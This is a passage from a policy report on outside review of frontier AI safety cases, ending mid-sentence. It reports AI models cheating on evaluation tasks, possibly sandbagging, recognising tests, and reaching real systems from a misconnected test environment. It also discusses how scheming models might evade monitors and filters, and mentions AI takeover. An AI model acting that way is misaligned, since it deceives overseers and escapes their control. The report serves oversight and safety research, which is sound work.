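Money is only one source of influence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that some of the same people appear on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, and that many of these organisations grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. His example is a METR board member and former chief operating officer who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Two evaluators with the same donors, friends and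 assumptions may make the same mistake, so hiring both adds less assurance than it seems to.

METR has itself disclosed some of these ties. In a statement Gyges quotes, it says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would disqualify many of these people from auditing Anthropic. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also acknowledges that its wish to keep good relations with the companies shaped the process. Participants could leave without publicity, and METR contested few redactions.

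METR's reports still have value despite these ties. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic's own assessment and published its view that the company's models may plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The experience that creates the friendships also lets METR's staff understand what they read. A shared fund would solve part of the problem. If four developers each had to pay $25 million a year into it, and trustees outside the industry chose the evaluators, a critical report on one developer would not endanger the evaluator's income. It might still endanger the evaluator's access, unless the law guaranteed it.

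### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The American system for reviewing aircraft safety failed even though it had expert reviewers, detailed standards and a regulator that can ground any aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of an airliner with its own engineers, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees approved designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

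For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. False sensor readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The US House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that delegation had created conflicts of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did the delegated work said they perceived undue pressure. In response, Congress required the FAA to approve the people in these posts and forbade managers to interfere with them.

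METR and Transluce employ their own embedded assessors, an important difference from Boeing's delegates, who worked for Boeing. But the AI companies choose which organisations to admit, and OpenAI also approves the individuals. The companies also control the flow of information, as Boeing did, and there is usually no regulator like the FAA to notice an omission.

Many FAA officials did not know how powerful MCAS had become after Boeing changed it during development. An AI evaluator could miss a change in the same way if it received a safety case in June and nobody told it that engineers had altered the monitoring in July. Evaluators therefore need the right to be told about changes as well as to see documents. A regulator that relies on evaluators also needs enough experts of its own to recognise a poor review.

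### Audits and levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits. In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he discusses the weaknesses of current state laws and AVERI's case for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. A company audit could cover unreleased models, security and the people who make decisions, which a test of one product would leave out.

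Brundage and other supporters of auditing propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time. Higher levels require more access and longer contact, and auditors accept fewer of the company's claims without checking them. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

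An auditor's level of access affects how well they can check a claim such as "our monitors check 99.9% of agents' actions". An auditor with little access might read the company's analysis and question the staff who wrote it. One with more access could draw their own sample from the logs. Neither method would reveal that an entire cluster of agents had left no logs. To rule that out, auditors would need an independent record of what the company's computers were doing, which requires auditing its computing power.

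A published level would also help readers compare reviews. Without one, a company can describe both a two-week test and a year of embedded work as "independent evaluation". But the level could mislead people, since a well-conducted AAL-1 audit of a very dangerous model might sound more reassuring than it should.

Homewood and colleagues examined a narrower kind of audit in 2025, the third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. They considered options for six decisions:

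- who conducts the review
- what information the reviewer can use
- how the reviewer judges compliance
- what the company discloses to the outside world
- how the findings affect development and deployment
- when reviews take place

For each decision they described minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches, so a company could start small and expand its reviews over time. They expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to cost money, create security risks and perhaps damage the company's reputation.

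A compliance review is easier than a safety case review because the reviewer only has to compare a company's conduct with its written promises. A company can therefore pass by promising little. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to an acceptable absolute level of risk, it removed a standard that a compliance reviewer could have held it to. A safety case reviewer has to ask whether the system is safe enough, even if the company has kept every promise.

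Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science. Companies seldom make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can rely on rules that most accountants accept, but an alignment auditor may have to choose between two tests that give opposite answers and are both open to doubt.

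Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) addresses half of this problem by building reviews around specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify and then report on publicly. This gives everyone the same question but not a reliable way to answer it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes's report that evaluators also use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

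Cotra's objection is a good reason to publish methods and evidence wherever possible instead of simply certifying a model as "safe". It is a weaker reason to delay reviews, because some checks depend more on access and persistence than on new science. An outsider can already establish whether a model was monitored, whether staff ignored an alert and whether a company left an awkward result out of its case.

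### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest requirements of the major rules for frontier developers. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

The code requires something close to a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. A developer that signs it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margins used and the conditions that would invalidate the reasoning. The developer must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless an exception applies, for example because the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or because the developer searched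 properly and found no suitable evaluator.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when dangerous tests often take place. Developers and the Commission could also disagree about where that exemption ends.

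California's SB 53 does not require a safety case or an outside review. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, though it can lawfully report that none did. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, and report critical incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law gives no one the power to block a release.

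The US government's approach is less settled. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement and does not ask for a safety case. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Officials can stop a model, but a developer cannot tell in advance what argument would satisfy them.

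Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI cited it for its four agreements. Such a pledge lets each company choose its reviewers and set their terms.

| Rule | Safety case | Outside review | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Close equivalent under the code | Required by the code, with exceptions | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
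| California's SB 53 | Not required | Not required, but the developer must disclose its use | None |
| US pre-release framework | Not required | Government access, if the company agrees | None in the framework, though officials have used export controls |
| White House accord | Not required | Pledged | None |

None of these rules makes developers wait for a regulator to accept their safety cases, as British offshore operators must. Even in Europe, developers can release a model before the Commission has judged their justification.

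### A standards body or resident examiners

California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although legislators are still learning what evaluators do, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

One option is an industry-run body that would write safety standards and check whether its members met them. It could draw on the companies' knowledge and revise its rules much faster than a legislature could. But its members would pay its staff and write the standards they themselves had to meet. An August article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, an American bill, because it would put independent oversight outside the AI companies. According to the article, the bill would create a market for verification that would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would bring in more reviewers,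 but developers would have a reason to hire lenient ones unless someone else chose the reviewers.

On a Lawfare podcast, Vinh Nguyen complained that the institutional models proposed for American AI oversight lack the design features that would make them credible, legitimate and independent. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) considers what AI oversight would need, drawing on her experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta finances the board through an irrevocable trust and has agreed to obey its rulings on individual posts, so the board does not lose its budget over a single unwelcome decision. AI developers could finance evaluators in the same way. But a dangerous training run is much harder to reverse than the removal of a post, so reviewers would have to rule before the harm occurred.

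Leicht proposes going further by placing resident examiners inside each AI company. A few people from a third-party organisation would work there permanently on the government's behalf, reading the company's Slack, looking through its logs and asking executives for interviews. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, long before there is a product to test. The examiners' reports would let the government intervene in time.

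This arrangement comes from banking, as Anthropic acknowledges. American supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks, and the law gives them access even if the bank dislikes their conclusions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of these supervisors, charges banks a compulsory assessment to pay for its work. METR's team at Anthropic has similar access to information but no legal backing.

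Examiners can also see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its weaknesses quickly enough. An AI company could move from a warning to a disaster much faster than a bank. A law that created resident examiners should therefore specify what happens when they object. One reasonable rule would let an examiner pause a training run or an internal deployment for up to 72 hours while a regulator with its own technical staff decided whether the developer's safety case still held.

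## Carrying out an outside review

Once reviewers have access, they need a method for testing the developer's argument. The fullest published example is a review of Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. A team of six led by Stephen Barrett describes it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that co-author Robin Bloomfield helped to invent. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, with much more help from the developer than Barrett's team had.

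Barrett's team worked from published documents. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified its top claim before the review began, and Google DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The team reports no reply from the company to its criticisms.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that one person's impression would not steer the rest. Taken together, these notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed at length. The structured work then had six main steps:

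1. Establish which decision the case supports and exactly what it claims.
2. Obtain a model of the system and its setting.
3. Map the routes to harm independently and compare them with the developer's.
4. Check the logic of each step in the argument.
5. Weigh the evidence.
6. Build counter-cases.

### The decision, the claim and the system

The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The company cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in its safety framework it called the approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh for a research paper, though a company invites that standard when it cites the paper in a model card.

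Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and, in another paper, had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers answered that until society agrees on one, the developer has to say what scale of harm its case covers. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether a $500 million loss would refute the claim.

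The top claim in the diagram was also broader than the argument for it. The claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but Phuong and colleagues argued only that it was "almost certainly incapable" of causing harm through scheming.

It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Google Cloud. A model that helps maintain Android might disrupt a billion phones, while one that helps a few researchers with their experiments has little chance of doing so. Wider deployment should therefore require stronger evidence.

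Because the company had published no model of the system, the reviewers drew one with 11 components. These include the people who set tasks and approve work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the language model. The reviewers say that Google DeepMind tested only the language model, which slightly overstates the gap because the testers also gave Gemini software for reasoning and planning. But most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, whereas a deployed model with a memory could learn about its surroundings over weeks.

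### Routes that need no stealth

The reviewers next brainstormed ways the model could cause severe harm and developed four of them. In two, the current model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits this. For example, a misaligned model that maintains a code scanner could add a rule to skip certain files. Even without misalignment, staff could weaken the defences by handing over so much work to the model that they no longer understand their own systems.

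In the third route, a misaligned model causes the harm directly. The fourth begins with an employee's mistake, and the reviewers illustrate it with three scenarios:

| Mistake | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher gives an agent a test environment with powerful credentials and open internet access. | Hack computers and plan far ahead |
| An engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger. | Write and modify code |
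| A security engineer rushes out an AI-written repair that contains a new weakness. | Find flaws and write code |

Stealth and situational awareness would help the model in each scenario, but it could do the damage without them. Even perfect results from Google DeepMind's tests of these abilities would therefore not rule the scenarios out. The first scenario resembles the later incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems from a test environment wrongly connected to the internet.

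Such routes refute the case only if they fall within its scope. An argument about scheming doesn't cover an accident involving a model with no hidden aim, but Google DeepMind's top claim does cover a misaligned model that exploits an employee's mistake. The company could have avoided some of this trouble by writing the narrower claim.

The reviewers then borrowed a method from car safety to judge how critical the case was. They considered how bad the harm could be, how many people or systems were exposed, and how easily someone could stop it once it began. The result pointed to the most demanding level of evidence. They would have compared their routes and rating with Google DeepMind's, but the company had published only short descriptions of three kinds of sabotage and no rating.

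### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Google DeepMind's central premise is that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees.

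They looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight and emphasised two cases:

- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. Within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders into the market, and it lost over $460 million.
- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.

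Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers' own definition of severe harm requires, but CrowdStrike meets the definition. That one counter-example makes the premise that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm" false as written.

These accidents are less clear evidence about deliberate misalignment, because nobody at either company was hiding a motive. Engineers release an enormous number of changes every year, and a few disastrous ones pass every check by bad luck. A saboteur has to find a change that does great damage but looks harmless to whoever approves it. The accidents prove that such changes exist, but not that someone of ordinary skill could find one on purpose. But a saboteur looks for weak points, which an honest engineer has no reason to do, and can pass off a failed attempt as a mistake.

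The counter-examples apply to some kinds of sabotage more than others. Crashing a service once only requires a model to hide its intentions until the update goes out, but corrupting safety research for months requires it to survive repeated scrutiny, and neither accident provides much evidence about that. The counter-examples are therefore a serious problem for Google DeepMind's argument about code sabotage, but a minor one for its arguments about sabotaging research and people's decisions.

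The reviewers mention a closer parallel only in an appendix. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that a trader had hidden huge unauthorised bets, which cost it about €4.9 billion. He deliberately deceived his supervisors for a long time, although he held a fairly junior post. A misaligned model resembles him more than it resembles an engineer who ships a bad update.

Google DeepMind could fix the premise by arguing for specific controls instead of "default oversight". It might require approval from two people for each change and release updates to a small group of machines first. It could then run drills to measure how often these controls stop deliberate sabotage.

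### Logic, evidence and counter-cases

Two reviewers each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, 10 of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged. The company deserves credit for its candour, but it had not resolved those 10 or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

One of the reviewers' objections is to the structure of the case, which treats a model as safe if it lacks either stealth or situational awareness. They argue that the setting can make up for the missing ability. A prompt may contain facts that the model could not have worked out, and a chain of harmless-looking actions may get past monitors that check one action at a time. They recommend showing that the model lacks both abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro's case would be hard to make under that rule, because the model came close to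 human performance on two of the stealth tests.

The reviewers weighed the evidence as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, but used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective. The results gave moderate confirmation that Gemini did not reliably show the abilities in these tests, but only weak confirmation that it would lack them in real use.

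Part of the reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on the same insight, that the model cannot finish its task without editing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests in the whole set. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. In one the model has to cover its tracks, and in the other it has to word forbidden content so that a filter misses it.

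The reviewers found this weighing the least useful step. The two people who did it valued the discipline but said its outputs "were not directly useful", and the team recommends it only if time permits. That recommendation seems too weak, since a board would want to know that nine of its eleven tests were nearly the same test. A hurried team could skip the grades but should still check how much the tests overlap.

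Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases. None of them argues that Gemini would cause severe harm, only that Google DeepMind had not shown that it couldn't:

- The tests cannot carry the conclusion. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, and a model that fails to act on what it knows may still know it.
- Human oversight is weaker than the company assumes. Reviewers get tired, trust the model too much and face more output than they can read.
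- Testing the model is not enough. The company might update it without repeating the tests, or let it work on the software that tests it. Commercial pressure might also weaken the controls.

The third counter-case adds the most because it covers the organisation around the model, which most of the earlier steps did not cover. The reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they blamed on the state of the field as much as on Google DeepMind. They also praised the case for being more open than most about its structure and weaknesses.

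### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR could question Anthropic while preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4, an internal review of that report and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR also listed assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one.

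Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. The published argument gave readers no way to discover that this claim was doubtful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

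METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into the newer model.

The second sabotage review took much less time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR published reviews of both versions. A third review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that the same model could automate research.

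| Review | Duration | METR's verdict | Effect of Anthropic's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, sabotage (October 2025) | Ten weeks | Agreed that the risk was very low | Significant issues fell from six to three, and minor ones from 17 to nine |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage (March 2026) | Three weeks | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | METR dropped two significant and six minor issues |
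| Opus 4.6, automated research (May 2026) | Seven weeks | Agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected changes that would resolve one significant and one minor issue |

The counts in the last column are only a rough guide, because METR also found new issues during the review. One significant issue that Anthropic resolved in March was about where bad goals come from. Anthropic had argued mainly about reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that a model could also acquire bad goals in earlier training on text or examples.

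METR's main disagreement in 2025 was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason at length to recognise a test or keep quiet about a bad motive, so it could do both "instinctively" and leave almost no trace.

By 2026 this doubt had grown. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. It suspected the model could recognise artificial scenarios, and it had seen misbehaviour that the assessment missed, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests of long tasks, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

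METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to decide before release doesn't have that evidence, and so might reach a less favourable verdict on the same documents.

### A survey of 16 employees

The review of automated research shows why a reviewer should judge the argument separately from its conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, in which the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

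METR obtained the questions and found several faults. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a safety threshold.

Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, but did not contact the 11 whose answers were reassuring. Even then, one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. METR thought the accurate summary was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

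METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. But it wrote that Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". Under a strict safety case regime, a report like Anthropic's would fail even though its conclusion was probably right. A regulator that asked METR only whether it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would not have learned that the evidence was inadequate.

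METR prepared a second version of this review that took into account the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version, which assesses the report as Anthropic first supplied it. The original is the better record because a review that assumes promised corrections depends on the developer making them.

### More access, more redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report were based on very different material. Jurkovic and colleagues examined the section on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

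According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the section on automated research. They started before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators in October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

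METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on a combined index of test scores, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

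In this work, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument and also produced its own estimate. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace, so it matters whether the true figure is 1.4 or 2.8. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking how METR reached its conclusions. METR saw less in its earlier reviews, but Anthropic redacted almost nothing from them.

METR (2026) discloses another kind of influence in a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR based the summary on API access and some information from Anthropic, and it directs readers to the report from inside the company for a fuller picture.

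### What the developer should hand over

Barrett's team spent much of its time reconstructing things that Google DeepMind could have supplied. Its recommendations, combined with METR's list of assumptions, give a practical checklist:

| Item | What the reviewer needs in it |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the company will do if the case holds, and whether the case is a justification or only research |
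| Argument | Every claim and the reasoning that links it to evidence, with terms such as "severe harm" defined |
| System | The exact model version, tools, memory, monitors and human roles |
| Setting | Who may use the model, for which tasks, with what permissions and under what oversight |
| Routes to harm | All the routes considered, how severe each one is, and why the list is complete |
| Tests | Prompts, tools, pass marks and how staff chose them, human scores, and precautions against sandbagging |
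| Controls in practice | Sample logs, monitor outputs, near misses, and proof that the controls were running |
| Doubts | Unresolved defeaters, the weakest parts of the argument, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Expiry | The date and the changes that would end the case's validity |
| Written assurances | Answers about facts that only the company knows, which employees can read and challenge |

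The last item should cover the kinds of questions METR asked. It asked whether training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, whether any earlier version had deliberately done badly on tests, and whether the model had abilities that METR could not examine with the access it had. It also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

The developer should also let reviewers run tests themselves where possible. If it has to withhold material, it should say that the material exists and explain its role in the argument. Barrett's team recommends listing the company, rather than named employees, as the author of the safety case, because people find it easier to criticise an organisation than a colleague.

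### What the reviewers should report

METR's documents are a good model for most of what a published review should state:

- which version of the case the reviewers examined, and when
- who asked for the review, who paid, and how much work it took
- what the reviewers saw, what the company refused, and what they had to take on trust
- who could edit, redact or veto the text, and whether any cuts affected the conclusions
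- separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the argument for it
- each disagreement, how serious it is, and what evidence would settle it
- any outside evidence that the verdict depends on, such as weeks of public use
- what the developer changed in response, with the original criticisms still available

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it had not done so for the August edition and thinks it should next time. The reviewers' client would then be the trust rather than the managers whose work they were judging.

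The list should also include a date after which nobody should rely on the review. Barrett's team published its criticisms long after the four months that Phuong and colleagues had allowed for their case had ended. The lessons about method were still useful, but they came too late for any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How much labour a review takes

Barrett's six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. They completed a single round of criticism and had no reply from the developer to assess. METR's work inside Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or a little over six person-months.

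Suppose a company releases three major models a year and writes four safety cases for each. At four person-months per review, it would need 48 person-months of outside work a year, or four full-time reviewers. A second round of the same size for every case would raise that to eight reviewers. Both numbers are small compared with a frontier developer's staff, but few people have the necessary mix of experience in safety engineering, machine learning and testing. Some of Barrett's reviewers had never worked on a safety case before.

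Delay is a more immediate problem than cost. A three-month review takes up most of the roughly 110 days between major models. Six people working full time could do the same four person-months in about three weeks, roughly as long as METR spent on Opus 4.6, if they had a complete set of documents on the first day. Barrett's team notes that, with close contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it. A developer in a hurry could ask for that first reading while its staff were still writing the case.

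## Proposals to reserve a fixed share of budget and compute

An outside review takes a few people a few weeks or months, but the evidence they examine costs far more to produce because developers have to test their models, monitor them and pay for research into how they work. Some researchers want developers to reserve a fixed share of their research budget or compute (computing power) for safety, so that safety teams don't have to compete with product teams for resources. These proposals cover safety work in general, and none sets money aside for writing or reviewing safety cases.

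### One third of research budgets

In the best-known proposal, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for at least one third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They released the first version in October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit in Britain. According to Mukherjee, in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, the group included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Both versions were nonbinding appeals, the first to companies and governments and the second, published in *Science* in May 2024, to "major tech companies and public funders".

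Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the R&D budget as comparable to funding for AI capabilities, which is only roughly right. A company with a $3 billion R&D budget would spend $1 billion on safety, leaving up to $2 billion for capabilities. As a sign that safety is neglected, they cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern it. Publications are a poor measure of spending, because a company can do expensive safety work without publishing it.

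The appeal lists nine research problems the money should go to, including honesty, robustness, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks. The list also covers reducing bias and reflecting the values of the people AI affects. A company could therefore comply by spending most of the reserved third on reducing bias, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

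Bengio and colleagues demand safety cases separately, in a passage on regulation. They want developers to carry the burden of proof, and governments to set the risk thresholds and employ experts to assess the cases. The research money could still help, because better tests for dangerous abilities would allow smaller safety margins. A developer could then support the same claim while holding back fewer harmless models.

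Some prominent researchers disagreed that the appeal was urgent. VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, for example, did not think current risks called for such measures.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

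The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's compute. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an article by Haykel for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes it as 20% of the company's "compute budget". If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its stock then doubled every year, the pledge would still cover only 20,000 chips, falling from 20% of the stock to 2.5% by July 2026.

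The team apparently did not get even this. Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had never allocated it the promised compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. By then both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and that it continued to uphold it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than the "AI safety" in the letter to the senators. OpenAI also did not address the report that the team had been short of compute. Leike's public complaint is consistent with that report,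 which makes the report more credible than it would be on anonymous testimony alone.

The pledge was hard to enforce as well as easy to misread. It set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could say until July 2027 that it still had time. The pledge also named nobody to check whether OpenAI had kept it. A similar promise today would need to state the total, the dates, which work counts and who will audit it.

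### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, automated AI research. The following week Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, proposed four ways for the government to do it within the United States:

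- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers
- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work
- an age limit on the models that companies use to automate AI research, so that a model could do this work only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training
- a ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would judge from safety cases

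Lifland and colleagues would start with whatever is easiest to enforce and work towards the risk ceiling, choosing either the minimum shares or the age limit as an intermediate step. Safety cases therefore enter the plan only at the last stage, and the 25% is not a budget for them.

The minimum shares would leave at most 5% of a company's compute for research that improves capabilities. To stop companies from relabelling such research as safety work, auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that hid a valuable training method in its safety work would have to give the method to its competitors. The publication rule fits basic research better than work on safeguards, because a published description of a filter can help people get round it.

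The government would also measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimum shares accordingly, so the first numbers wouldn't have to be right. If models kept improving too quickly under a 70% share for customers, the government could raise that share.

On 18 November, two members of the same group proposed limiting capability research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a cap of 15% as their example. They count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. Their illustration of a reallocation shows how a company might divide its compute:

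| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| R&D that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Filters and monitors against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |

The remainder is mostly idle compute. In this illustration, most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. A cap alone doesn't guarantee any compute for safety research, since a company could give all the freed compute to customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

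### Who gives up the compute?

A company that raises its safety share has to take compute from another use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist at Texas A&M University models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. The model covers the period, 18 months at full speed, between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

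Capability research slows down by less than the cut in its compute. At a given date and level of capability, its pace relative to full speed is

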